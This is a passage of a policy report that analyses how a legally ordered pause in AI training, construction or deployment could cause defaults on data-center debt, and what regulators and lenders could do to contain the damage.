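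He expects the losses to emerge slowly. Many of these lenders do not depend on short-term funding, private loans rarely trade, and SPVs can renegotiate out of public view. A bad outcome might be a long run of delayed projects, failed refinancings and lower fund valuations. This makes a sudden panic less likely, but regulators might have to decide how to respond without knowing how much had been lost.

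Hepp and Furman reach similar conclusions, both reasoning that the riskiest positions are held outside banks by investors who have borrowed relatively little. Both arguments could weaken as the debt grows. Furman says he is also nervous, because a serious problem would probably come from something nobody has modeled. He takes comfort from the high interest rates that lenders charge weak AI borrowers, because they suggest that lenders recognize the risk, whereas lenders in 2006 thought their securities were safe.

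### What official assessments cover

Central banks and international bodies discussed AI finance repeatedly in 2026. They agree that the risk is growing but emphasize different parts of it.

The Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report of November 13 included a section on data-center debt for the first time. In September and October, the Fed surveyed 23 contacts at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms, and 87% listed AI among the notable threats to financial stability, compared with half in the spring. The report describes the banking system as sound, with capital near record levels. In late October, corporate bond investors were still asking for less extra interest over Treasury bonds than the long-run norm, so lenders had not withdrawn from companies in general.

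Three days later, Governor Barr warned in Milan that a lack of information can make a sell-off worse, because investors find it "hard to know where risk resides." Investors who cannot tell which funds hold bad loans may withdraw from sound funds too. A halt would create this uncertainty, because few outsiders know which contracts excuse a customer from paying.

According to Schmedders, the ECB warned in November that AI debt was linking parts of the financial system and that several investments could lose value at once if confidence faltered. In the ECB's May review, Cera and colleagues had judged that private credit alone was unlikely to cause systemic instability in the euro area. The two statements are compatible because the May study considered private credit, while the November warning covered all kinds of AI debt.

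The May study also simulated how losses might spread. It started with a wave of defaults in private credit, added defaults on software companies' other debt, and finally assumed that share prices fell by 30% and high-yield bonds lost 25%. Banks never lost more than 1.3% of their equity. Insurers and pension funds lost much more, and by far the largest part of their losses came from the fall in market prices in the last step. According to the study, these investors could generally wait for prices to recover, because their customers cannot all demand their money at once.

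In August, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers as chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. He listed "stretched asset valuations" in AI among several weaknesses that left markets open to a correction, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bank of England governor warns of AI-related financial system risks* (2026). Tobias Adrian, long the head of the International Monetary Fund's capital markets department, also began with share prices in his June speech, *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026), asking whether the rapid rise in AI valuations should count as a source of systemic risk.

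| Assessment | Main concern | What starts the trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, November | Hidden commitments and fast-growing debt | Disappointing AI results or a general fall in risky assets |
| Barr, November | Investors cannot see who holds the risk | A change in investor sentiment |
| ECB, November | AI debt links separate markets | A loss of confidence in the boom |
| Cera and colleagues, May | Falling market prices at insurers and pension funds | Defaults in private credit, especially among software companies |
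| Bailey, August | Stretched valuations | A market correction |
| Hepp | Junior lenders outside the banks | A severe reassessment of AI debt |
| Van Nieuwerburgh and Su | Payment links among AI companies | Low productivity |

All of these begin with a market or economic shock, not a government order. Hepp comes closest to considering such an order, because he counts the AI Kill Switch Act as a risk to demand, but he does not estimate what a shutdown would cost lenders. The Fed may be the first to estimate this. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, said in November that staff had started modeling AI scenarios, from a growth boom to an AI disappointment. The scenarios also include attacks on critical infrastructure, and a serious attack might lead to a halt.

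### Whether a legal halt would be worse

A halt could be harsher than an ordinary downturn. In a downturn, weaker demand lowers the price of computing, which attracts new customers, but a lower price cannot bring back a use that the law forbids. A halt could also hit every lab on the same day, leaving none to take over another's data centers and chips.

Other differences would make a halt milder than a downturn. A halt leaves the technology intact, so its value could return when the order ends, whereas a downturn may show that AI is worth less than investors thought. Most of the contracts would still require payment. Some of the losses might also have happened without a halt, and those should not be counted as part of its cost. Schmedders notes that the research firm Gartner projects that through 2030 AI revenue will fall $4.9 trillion short of what data-center owners need to cover their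 costs and earn a decent return.

No published estimate combines these effects, but Hepp's inventory can help show how bad the outcome would have to be to cause a credit crisis. The table applies different default rates to the $545 billion of debt that the hyperscalers do not owe directly, and assumes that they repay their own bonds.

| Share of the $545 billion that defaults | Share of the defaulted debt that lenders lose | Total credit loss |
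|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | About $55 billion |
| 50% | 50% | About $136 billion |
| 75% | 60% | About $245 billion |
| 100% | 70% | About $380 billion |

The first two rows roughly match Hepp's range. To exceed it, a halt would have to cost lenders more than about 26% of the $545 billion, for example if 60% of the debt defaulted and lenders lost half of that amount.

A training halt alone probably would not trigger a credit crisis. Labs could keep serving customers, their contracts would usually require them to keep paying for computing, and much of the debt depends on tenants with other income. Shareholders could still lose as much as in Hepp's scenario, because AI share prices depend heavily on models that do not exist yet. Lenders' losses would come later, mostly from borrowers that had to refinance during the halt.

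A construction moratorium would concentrate the damage in unfinished projects. Lenders to those projects could lose most of what they had paid out, while lenders to finished buildings might gain from the shortage. Losses would exceed Hepp's range only if unfinished buildings secured much more of the debt than seems likely, or if investors came to believe that AI itself would be restricted next.

A long deployment ban on every lab's main models could push losses beyond the range, because the labs would lose the income that pays for nearly everything below the hyperscalers. A capacity shutdown of a year or more almost certainly would, because it would stop customers' payments, excuse many customers from paying, and leave the chips to lose value while idle. It would also hurt the companies that have guaranteed other borrowers' debts.

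Even the $380 billion in the last row is a little over 1% of US GDP, and the investors who would lose most of it have relatively little debt of their own. Spillovers could add to the losses. If Hepp's figures left out payment spillovers entirely and the ratio from "Clouds of Credit" applied, his range would rise to $86 billion to $200 billion, and the worst row of the table would exceed $500 billion. A loss of that size would be very large for private credit funds, some insurers and their investors.

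A pause would become a credit crisis only if something else also failed, such as a large life insurer, a group of heavily indebted hedge funds or the Treasury bond market. The trillions of dollars lost on shares would be more likely to cause such a failure than losses on data-center loans, because share prices fall within hours and investors who have borrowed against their shares have to respond at once.

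When a halt happens matters almost as much as what kind of halt it is. If debt comes to finance most of the buildout, a halt in 2030 would hit several times as much debt as one in 2027, with less equity to absorb the losses. The evidence that losses would stay contained is based on the financial system of late 2026 and will become less reliable with each year of borrowing.

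## What authorities could do to contain the damage

A central bank can lend to a borrower that has run short of cash, but it can't restore income lost to a government ban. A borrower is illiquid if it can't pay what is due today but will eventually earn enough to repay its debts. It is insolvent if it will never earn enough, and then its owners, lenders or taxpayers have to take a loss. A pause could leave AI borrowers in either position, often depending on how long it lasted.

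### When lending stops helping

The SPV in the earlier example had $1.67 billion to refinance and ten years of rent left at $300 million a year, but it couldn't borrow enough from private lenders at 12%. An official loan of $1.67 billion at 8% would let it refinance the full amount. The rent would cover the loan payments 1.2 times, and the loan would be fully repaid by the end of the lease.

Now suppose a capacity shutdown stops the rent, and a central bank lends the SPV, at 6% interest, the money for every debt payment until the shutdown ends.

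| Length of halt | Debt when rent resumes | Annual payment needed to repay it by the end of the lease | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | $1.67 billion | $227 million | 1.32 |
| 1 year | $1.77 billion | $260 million | 1.15 |
| 2 years | $1.88 billion | $302 million | 0.99 |
| 3 years | $1.99 billion | $356 million | 0.84 |

After a two-year halt, the rent can no longer repay the debt. More lending would only move some of the loss from private lenders to the central bank. The SPV could still repay its debt after a slightly longer halt if the building were worth something when the lease ended.

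Chips leave less time. The neocloud in the earlier example owes $4.8 billion after two years, and its chips have three years of useful life left. If a halt takes up one of those years, the chips have to earn 50% more in each of the other two to repay the loan, even before interest.

If a halt had no end date, officials might not know whether a borrower was illiquid or insolvent.

Bankruptcy is the usual way to divide a loss that lending can't prevent. The data center remains afterwards, and a new owner who bought it cheaply can charge less rent and still make money. But *The Primary and Secondary Corporate Credit Facilities* (Boyarchenko, Cox and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that bankruptcy destroys about 10% of a company's value, and adds that the courts would work less efficiently if many companies failed at once.

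### The corporate credit facilities of 2020

The Federal Reserve faced a similar problem in March 2020, when US states were closing businesses to slow Covid-19. In the last two weeks of that month, investors withdrew almost $200 billion from corporate bond funds. The extra interest companies paid over Treasury bonds, known as the spread, rose by about 2.5 percentage points for investment-grade companies and 5.5 points for those rated below investment grade. The lower-rated companies sold almost no new bonds between March 4 and April 16.

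On March 23 the Fed announced two facilities for corporate debt, its first intervention in that market. One would buy new bonds directly from companies, and the other would buy existing bonds and shares in bond funds from investors. Together they could buy up to $750 billion. The Treasury committed $75 billion to absorb the first losses, so the Fed would lose money only if the facilities lost more than that.

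The Fed started buying fund shares on May 12 and individual bonds on June 16. By the end of the year it had spent $14 billion, less than 2% of the maximum. No company used the facility for new bonds. The Fed had sold or been repaid for all its holdings by August 31, 2021.

The announcement had a much larger effect than the purchases. Within a week, spreads fell by about 1.5 points for companies rated BBB and 1.1 points for those with higher ratings. Investment-grade companies sold a record $1.86 trillion of bonds that year. However, the announcement alone was not quite enough, as spreads stopped falling between April 9 and May 12 and started falling again once the Fed began to buy.

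Boyarchenko and her coauthors work at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which ran the facilities, and the Fed announced several other programs at about the same time. Better evidence comes from bonds that the Fed first excluded and later accepted. Companies that had recently lost their investment-grade ratings did not qualify until April 9. NBER's *The Impact of the Fed's Steps to Preserve Liquidity during the Pandemic* reports that their spreads rose by 3.4 points in the ten days after the first announcement, in March, and fell by 2.5 points in the ten days after the Fed included them. *The Causal Effect of the Fed's Corporate Credit Facilities* (Momin and Li, 2020) also found that eligible companies gained more from the March announcement and ineligible ones more from the April expansion.

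The Fed's intervention in 2020 is good evidence that a central bank can quickly reopen a bond market to sound companies, but not that it can rescue companies whose business is illegal. The Fed did not replace the sales that closed businesses had lost. Congress replaced some of them by spending about $3 trillion in the first half of that year, including small-business loans that the government later forgave.

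The Fed also expected the closures to be short. It would buy new bonds only if they matured within four years, and existing bonds only if they matured within five. Investors could reasonably assume that most restaurants and airlines would reopen in that time, but they would have less reason to assume that an AI halt with no end date would be over by then.

### Legal limits on emergency lending

The Fed used an emergency power in Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which lets it lend to borrowers other than banks. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability and terms of credit* (2022) sets out the conditions. At least five members of the Fed's board must normally find circumstances "unusual and exigent", and the Treasury secretary must approve. Borrowers must be unable to get adequate credit from banks, and the interest rate must be above the normal market rate. New lending must stop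 after a year unless the board and the secretary renew the program.

Two other conditions would matter more in a pause. The program must support a whole market or sector of the financial system and have at least five eligible borrowers, and the Fed can't design it to save particular companies from bankruptcy. A facility for the five hyperscalers would barely meet the five-borrower minimum and might still look like help for particular companies. A facility for all investment-grade bonds would be much safer legally.

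The Fed also can't lend to an insolvent borrower, which includes a company that has generally failed to pay its "undisputed debts" over the previous 90 days. A tenant that withheld rent while arguing in court that a halt excused it from paying might not count as insolvent under that rule, but its landlord might if it had missed loan payments that nobody disputed. The Fed can also declare a borrower insolvent for other reasons.

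Congress added another obstacle in December 2020, though lawyers disagree about how much it limits the Fed. Pat Toomey, the Republican senator who drafted the provision, said in the Congressional Record (2020) that the Fed could not create another facility with the same purpose as either corporate bond facility without Congress's approval. He made an exception for the Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility (TALF), which lends to investors who own securities backed by pools of loans, because an earlier version dated from 2008.

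The law firm White & Case reads the law much more narrowly. Its *Unlucky* points out that the ban on any facility that is "the same as" an earlier one applies to money from the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund. Another section preserves the Fed's other emergency powers. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, has described the law both ways. Its *The Federal Reserve's Response to COVID-19* says Congress prohibited the Fed from reopening the programs, while its *Treasury and Federal Reserve Financial Assistance in Title IV* describes a ban on using the fund's money to reopen them.

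White & Case's reading fits the wording better, and a senator's account of what he meant doesn't change the text that Congress passed. The Fed could therefore probably buy corporate bonds again, but it would need someone else to absorb the first losses. Congress could provide new money to cover them, or private lenders could take them, as JPMorgan did when the Fed helped it buy the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008. The Fed could also lend less against each dollar of collateral, but that would give weak borrowers less cash.

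### Which AI borrowers would qualify

According to the New York Fed's *FAQs* (2020), a company had to have an investment-grade rating on March 22, 2020, the day before the announcement, to be eligible. If several major agencies rated it, at least two had to rate it investment grade. A company downgraded later could still qualify if it stayed within three notches of investment grade. Companies that borrowed directly also needed significant operations and most of their employees in the United States.

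If the Fed revived these rules during a pause, they would treat AI debt roughly as follows:

| Debt | Eligible under the 2020 rules? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' bonds | Mostly, if they mature within five years | Investment-grade companies |
| Oracle's bonds | Yes, if they mature within five years, but only just | S&P gives Oracle the lowest rating that qualified |
| CoreWeave's unsecured notes | No | CoreWeave is below investment grade |
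| Loans secured on chips | No | The Fed planned to buy new syndicated loans but never started |
| Hyperion's bonds | No | They mature in 2049 |
| Private credit loans to developers | No | Most have no public rating, and the Fed bought only bonds and fund shares |
| Data-center asset-backed securities | Possibly, through TALF | The Fed would have to accept them as collateral |

The 2020 rules would therefore cover much of the $520 billion of hyperscaler bonds in Hepp's inventory but very little of the other $545 billion, so they would help the borrowers that need it least. An SPV would have trouble qualifying even with a high rating, because Boyarchenko and colleagues explain that the Fed looked at the issuer's overall financial health rather than at collateral or special guarantees. This would be a problem for Hyperion, whose rating depends on Meta's promises.

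SPVs could still benefit indirectly. If Oracle could refinance its bonds, it would have more cash to pay rent, and its landlords could pay their own lenders. But the Fed could hold no more than $11.25 billion of any one company's debt, which equals about eight months of the estimated rent on the Oracle leases that had not begun by August 2026.

The date the Fed uses for ratings could decide whether Oracle qualifies. Suppose a training halt begins on March 1, all the major rating agencies cut Oracle below investment grade on March 10, and the Fed announces a facility on March 20. Oracle qualifies if the Fed uses ratings from the end of February, but not if it uses ratings from March 19. In the second case, Oracle's bonds could fall further as investors switch to eligible ones.

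TALF has the clearest legal basis for being revived. In 2020, any US company could borrow from it if the company owned eligible securities and had an account with a primary dealer, one of the firms that trade directly with the Fed, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Fed Facilities/Programs Summary* (2020). If it were revived, an insurer could use its data-center securities as collateral for a TALF loan instead of selling them in a panic. However, Hepp counts only about $60 billion of infrastructure and asset-backed securities, so TALF would cover a small part of AI debt.

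The Fed could write broader rules that covered loans, SPVs and longer maturities, but the Treasury would have to provide much more protection against losses. In 2020, each dollar of Treasury money supported $10 of investment-grade debt but only $3 to $7 of riskier assets. At those lower ratios, buying all $545 billion would require $78 billion to $182 billion from the Treasury. Hepp estimates that lenders would lose a similar amount, $60 billion to $140 billion, in a severe downturn. There is therefore a real chance that taxpayers would lose most of the Treasury's contribution, especially if lenders sold their worst loans to the facility first.

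### The dispute over a public backstop

A public backstop is a government or central-bank promise to lend, guarantee or buy debt when private lenders will not. On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a government guarantee "that allows the financing to happen" (Wheeler, 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*). According to Storyboard18, she reasoned that a guarantee could lower interest rates and let the company borrow more for each dollar of its own money.

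That second effect is an example of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. In the earlier example, the SPV's owners put $400 million toward a $2.6 billion building. If a guarantee let the SPV borrow 95% of the cost, the owners would need only $130 million. The government would bear any loss beyond the first 5% of the building's value.

Friar withdrew the remark the same day. "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments," she wrote, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then wrote that the company did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centers, Tom's Hardware reports. Unnamed officials confirmed that the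 administration had no plans for a backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

Sacks also pointed out that the United States had several leading AI companies. That is a good reason not to rescue one lab, because its competitors could take over its customers and data centers, but it applies less to a pause that stops every lab at once. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, similarly argues that technology companies fail all the time and that none is too big to fail in the way banks are. But pension funds, insurers and banks now hold the debt behind AI companies' data centers, and a government might want to protect those lenders even if it would let a lab fail.

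Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, doubted the denials. In the committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025), she describes a familiar pattern in which companies borrow heavily, make risky bets and then demand a bailout to prevent a crash. In January 2026 she called loan guarantees and tax credits "important tools" but objected to using them to enrich executives and investors while taxpayers took the risk (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

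A backstop can affect lending even if no government promises one. In an August 14, 2026 note, Bank of America analysts led by Yuri Seliger argued that the Fed's 2020 facilities had "permanently reduced the risk premium" on investment-grade corporate debt. They wrote that the Fed could reactivate the facilities as needed, according to Dow Jones' *The Debt-Fueled AI Build-Out May Already be Too Big to Fail*. Spreads on this debt were then just under 0.8 percentage points, close to historic lows, despite several $25 billion bond sales by AI companies.

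Matt Brill, who runs North American investment-grade credit at the investment firm Invesco, disagreed. He said that "nothing is too big to fail" and that it was too early to discuss a backstop, because markets were working well and the main AI borrowers had "incredible balance sheets".

Low spreads fit both explanations, and so does the autumn sell-off, when hyperscalers kept borrowing heavily while CoreWeave's notes fell sharply. Unlike CoreWeave, the hyperscalers would have qualified for the 2020 facilities, but they also have far more income. Bank of America has an interest in the subject too. Two days before the note, it announced a $250 billion program to finance US infrastructure, including digital infrastructure (Bank of America, 2026).

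Given the 2020 law, the analysts are too confident that the Fed can simply reactivate the facilities, but investors may expect help anyway. Boyarchenko and colleagues note that the Fed revived a 2008 program for short-term company debt when the pandemic began, and that markets might expect it to revive the corporate bond facilities too. If that expectation lowered the hyperscalers' interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point, they would save about $1.3 billion a year on their $520 billion of bonds. That is too little to explain the AI boom, but it would encourage some extra borrowing.

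The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, wants Congress to rule out a bailout in advance. Its paper *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse* warns that losses could reach ordinary people's pensions and life insurance. In its wider proposals, the institute argues that the government has already started bailing out the industry through tax breaks, investments in AI companies and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centers. These measures are better described as subsidies, because they encourage construction rather than rescue failing companies. But they increase the debt that a later government might feel pressure to bail out.

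A promise never to bail anyone out is hard to believe, because a future Congress could break it during a crisis. The promise would be more convincing if Congress and regulators also reduced the damage that defaults would cause.

### Writing a pause that lenders can survive

Letting labs keep selling their existing models would probably prevent more defaults than any other term of a halt. A lab like Anthropic could keep paying many of its bills from that revenue, at no cost to taxpayers. This would be less safe, however, because any danger from models already in use would remain. It would also let labs save money for a new round of training when the halt ended. If the existing models were the reason for the halt, officials could not offer this term.

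Advance notice would give borrowers time to prepare. The US Congress gave years of notice in December 2020, when it ordered an 85% cut by 2036 in the production and use of hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases used mainly for cooling. It published the schedule for the cuts and guaranteed supplies for six essential uses, including medical inhalers and semiconductor manufacturing, for at least five years. Lenders could use the schedule to avoid financing a factory that would have to close before it repaid its loan.

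A government could lower a cap on training computing in announced steps. But advance notice gives labs time to rush through the training runs that the cap is meant to prevent. It can also frighten lenders early, so that borrowers have trouble refinancing before the pause begins. A long schedule suits a risk that grows slowly, but an emergency may leave no time for notice.

A construction moratorium could exempt projects already under way. This would protect lenders that financed half-finished buildings, but it would also allow some of the computing capacity the moratorium was meant to prevent. Developers who expected an exemption might hurry to break ground, so lawmakers would need to exempt only projects begun before they announced the proposal.

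A government could also let developers finish the building but prohibit the installation of new AI chips. If the tenant had an unconditional lease, the building's lenders would still receive rent. The tenant would be paying for an empty building, so this works better for a tenant like Meta, which has other income, than for one that needs income from the chips to pay its rent.

A temporary standstill on covenants would stop lenders from demanding early repayment if a halt lowered a borrower's income. On its own, it would help few borrowers. In the earlier example, it would save the SPV only if rent fell by between 21% and 24%. At 21%, the lenders can demand the whole loan back, and at 24%, the SPV can't make its payments even with a standstill.

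A standstill on payments would help many more borrowers, but it would move the cash shortage to their lenders. If the SPV stopped paying for six months, its lenders would go without about $113 million. A pension fund could probably wait for that money, but a fund facing withdrawals might have to sell other loans. Lenders might also charge more in future if they expected a government to suspend payments again. Officials could reduce these costs by setting a short time limit and requiring borrowers to stop paying dividends.

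The government could offer compensation even where the Constitution does not require it, which would move the loss to taxpayers. Paying only the interest would be much cheaper than repaying the loans. In the example, interest on $1.67 billion at 6% is about $100 million a year. If the government paid the interest during a three-year halt and the lenders postponed repayment of the principal, the debt would not grow, and the rent over the remaining seven years would be just enough to repay it. Without help, the coverage ratio after three years would be 0.84.

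A government that paid the interest on all $545 billion of debt other than the hyperscalers' bonds would spend about $38 billion a year, at an average rate of 7%. Much of that would be wasted on borrowers whose tenants were still paying rent. The government could instead pay only where an order had stopped the borrower's income, and only on debt that existed before a set date, so that nobody borrowed more to claim the support. It could also take a share of the borrower's future profits, as the Treasury did by accepting rights to buy shares in the insurer AIG during its 2008 rescue.

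Companies could reach a similar result without public money by agreeing on contract terms beforehand. A lease could provide that if a government order closes the data center, the tenant pays no rent during the closure and the lease is extended by the same length of time. The loan would also mature later, and unpaid interest would accrue. After a two-year halt, the SPV in the example would owe $1.88 billion, but it would again have ten years of rent ahead, and its coverage ratio would be 1.18 instead of 0.99. After a three-year halt, the ratio would be 1.11.

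In return, the tenant would commit to renting the building for longer. The lenders would wait longer for their money and might charge slightly more for loans with this clause. The clause works only for assets that last. A two-year halt uses up 40% of a chip's five-year life, and extending the lease can't restore it. For chips, the supplier, customer and lender would have to agree in advance on how to divide that loss.

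Few companies have reason to propose such a clause alone. A developer that asks its lenders to accept delayed payments during a halt may lose the loan to one that doesn't ask. Regulators could help by publishing a standard clause or by requiring one in projects that receive federal support. The clause would reduce the financial damage from a safety order, but a tenant that owed nothing during a halt would have less reason to avoid causing one. The clause could therefore exclude orders that result from the tenant's own violations, as CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI does.

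### Measures available before any pause

Regulators could start by finding out who would have to pay whom in a pause. AI Now wants a public register listing every data-center project's developers, users, lenders and ultimate owners, including those behind SPVs. It also wants Congress to stop public companies from using SPVs to keep data-center investments off their balance sheets, or at least to investigate the deals. Four Democratic senators, including Warren, have asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior US financial regulators, to investigate AI debt.

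To predict what a pause would do, investors would need to know who the parties are, when each lease allows the tenant to leave, what each guarantee covers and which payments a government order excuses. Companies keep many of these terms secret, and some would object that publishing them would help competitors. Companies could instead give regulators the full contracts and publish only the totals, such as the rent that would stop after a 30-day shutdown.

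AI Now also proposes barring pension funds from buying or keeping risky securities tied to data centers. A ban on new purchases would limit future losses at little cost. Ordering funds to sell what they already hold, particularly while prices are low, could cause the kind of forced sale that regulators want to avoid. It would also lock in losses that the funds might have avoided by holding on.

Stricter capital rules could help lenders absorb losses. If a bank funds a $100 million loan with $13 million of its shareholders' money, a 15% loss uses up all of that money and $2 million more. If the bank had been required to use $20 million, it would have $5 million left. Regulators could apply the higher requirement to loans whose repayment depends on an AI lab's income or on an unfinished building, and exempt loans to Microsoft or an electric utility.

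Supervisors should also check that banks add up their loans that depend on the same tenant. Stricter rules would raise borrowing costs and slow construction, and could push more lending to private credit funds, where regulators see less of it. Insurance regulators would therefore need similar rules for the insurers that invest in those funds.

The most useful preparation would be a stress test that includes a pause. The Fed's staff are already modeling AI scenarios, but none that Warsh described involves a legal halt. Supervisors could add scenarios that do, such as a three-year training halt, a national construction moratorium, a one-year ban on the leading models and a six-month capacity shutdown. Each should also include a sharp fall in AI share prices, because most of the losses would be in those shares.

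For each scenario, banks and insurers would report which borrowers would lose income, which contracts would still require payment and which loans would come due during the halt. They would also estimate the amount that private credit funds would draw from their credit lines, and whether guarantors such as Broadcom and Nvidia could pay several claims at once. Supervisors could then rerun the test with some of the terms above, such as an exemption for unfinished buildings, to see how many defaults each would prevent.

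Testing banks alone would miss much of the problem, because funds and insurers hold the riskiest loans. Regulators have less power to demand information from private credit funds than from banks, but they could get some of it from the banks that lend to the funds. Publishing the results might lead investors to think a pause was likely and charge borrowers more. Supervisors already publish tests of severe recessions without predicting one, and they could present a pause as a hypothetical too.

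## The argument that AI is too big to pause

AI would be "too big to pause" if regulators didn't order a pause they otherwise thought was right because they feared the financial damage. This could happen even if they had prepared for a pause. The phrase has no settled use in debates about AI, and no official or economist seems to have made the full argument, so anyone who wants to test it has to reconstruct it from statements that come close.

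### How the claim differs from "too big to fail"

A company is too big to fail if its collapse would do so much harm that the government would rescue it. An opinion piece in The Fulcrum applied the label to AI labs, comparing them with a US bank that had grown too fast in the 1970s. "Too big to pause" means that the government would hold back from ordering AI companies to stop work. Those companies may be healthy, whereas a rescue comes after a company gets into trouble.

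A person can oppose both a pause in AI and a bailout of AI companies. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "We can't afford to go backwards." Some readers took this as support for a bailout. Asianet Newsable reports that he replied that he opposed bailouts and did not think AI companies needed one.

The claim does not depend on lobbying either, because officials could decide against a pause without hearing from any company. The heads of two companies with enormous computing commitments have called for slower development. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes a September plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a slowdown coordinated among companies and governments. OpenAI's Sam Altman also supported pacing development. Neither man was asking for a long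 shutdown of his own products, so their support is weak evidence of how they would respond to one.

A government can consider the financial harm a pause would cause without committing the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing a project because of money already spent. If an SPV has spent $1.2 billion on a half-finished building, that spending is no reason to continue, because the money is gone whether or not work continues. But if stopping would bankrupt a lender that also finances hospitals, the government can reasonably take the future harm to those hospitals into account.

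### The closest statements so far

Sacks went further in May 2026, two months after leaving his White House post. He wrote that stopping progress in AI would be "equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" and that AI had supplied 75% of GDP growth in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026). At the time, he was a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (Stocktwits, *AI Spending Surge Could Add 3% To US GDP*, 2026).

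His own figures do not support the comparison. The economy grew at an annual rate of 2% that quarter, so AI would have contributed 1.5 percentage points and everything else 0.5. If AI investment had stayed level, the economy would still have grown, though slowly.

A sudden fall in AI investment would do more harm. The hyperscalers are projected to make more than $800 billion in capital investments in 2026, about 2.5% of US GDP. Some of that money goes abroad or buys imported equipment, so US production would fall by less than that. *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (Yglesias, 2026) adds that the resources now devoted to AI would otherwise be used elsewhere. Electricians could wire factories instead of data centers, though they might need months to find the work.

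The consultancy Capital Economics reached a similar view in November. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that the firm thinks a retreat in AI investment is unlikely to cause a US recession if demand for AI services holds up. It expects economies that supply the equipment, such as Taiwan and South Korea, to suffer more. A training halt or a construction moratorium could leave demand for AI services intact, but a deployment ban or a capacity shutdown would contradict the firm's main assumption that demand holds up.

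Sacks's argument was also about growth rather than debt, and it would apply equally if the hyperscalers had paid for every data center in cash. Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026) comes closer to the debt argument by describing the financial system as "load-bearing" on AI spending that may never pay off, but it does not discuss a pause.

### The argument step by step

The full argument needs five claims:

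1. A pause would cause many AI borrowers to default.
2. The losses would spread widely enough to cause a credit crisis.
3. Authorities could not contain the crisis at an acceptable cost.
4. Authorities expect all of this when they decide whether to order a pause.
5. They give it more weight than the danger that made them consider a pause.

Fear of a credit crisis could deter officials from pausing AI even if the fear is mistaken, and a real risk would not deter them if they had not noticed it. The evidence on defaults, contagion and containment shows whether officials should fear a crisis. There is less evidence on whether they actually do.

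### Whether a pause would do that much damage

The claim about defaults is too broad because it covers every kind of pause. Only a long deployment ban on every lab, or a long capacity shutdown, seems likely to cause defaults across most non-hyperscaler debt.

Even then, a credit crisis would probably require something else to fail. Someone who believes AI is too big to pause could reply that the fall in share prices might cause that failure, and would hurt households even if it didn't.

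Economists estimate how much less households spend when their shares lose value. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, uses the standard figure of 2 cents for each dollar lost. A $10 trillion loss would then cut spending by $200 billion, or about 0.65% of GDP, which he thinks would probably not push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute gives a higher figure of about $35 billion for a $1 trillion loss, or 3.5 cents per dollar (West (2026), *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*). At that rate, the $14 trillion loss at the top of Hepp's stress test would cut spending by $490 billion, or about 1.6% of GDP.

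If hyperscalers also stopped all capital spending in the same year, total spending, including some on imports, could fall by roughly 3% to 4% of GDP. That could cause a serious recession, though it is a much harsher case than the retreat Capital Economics considered. A moratorium that exempted projects under way would spread the fall over several years, and the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates to soften it. Still, for most kinds of pause, a recession is a more realistic fear than a credit crisis.

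### Whether authorities could contain it

The financial damage from a pause would be cheapest to contain if labs could keep selling their existing models. If a model already in wide use were dangerous, the government would have to stop its sale and either accept more financial damage or spend more to limit it.

Politics could also limit the response, since both Sacks and Elizabeth Warren have opposed a bailout. A firm promise of no bailout encourages lenders to be careful before a pause, but it also increases the damage officials should expect from a pause. Regulators who make that promise therefore have more reason to limit AI borrowing early.

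### What officials have said

No US official or legislator appears to have publicly argued against a halt on the grounds that it would cause defaults on AI debt. President Trump has mostly talked about China. On September 14, 2026, after Amodei's call for a slowdown, Trump wrote of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centers and said that only China was happy about it. Edelson (2026), in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*, also quotes him as writing "Don't kill the Golden Goose!", which appeals to the wealth AI creates but does not mention lenders.

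ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributes federal inaction to Trump's opposition, the House speaker's deference to the White House and partisan gridlock. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, pointed out that Congress had not even passed a budget. Such gridlock might keep Congress from ordering a pause even if AI companies had no debt.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would be the official most likely to worry about debt. In early October he criticized AI "alarmism" but said that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, 2026). Later that month he dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed "systemic" economic risks (Ruberry, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*, 2026). If he meant it, his wariness of restrictions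 does not come from fear of a credit crisis. But a Treasury secretary who thought a crisis was likely would have good reason not to say so, because the remark could frighten lenders.

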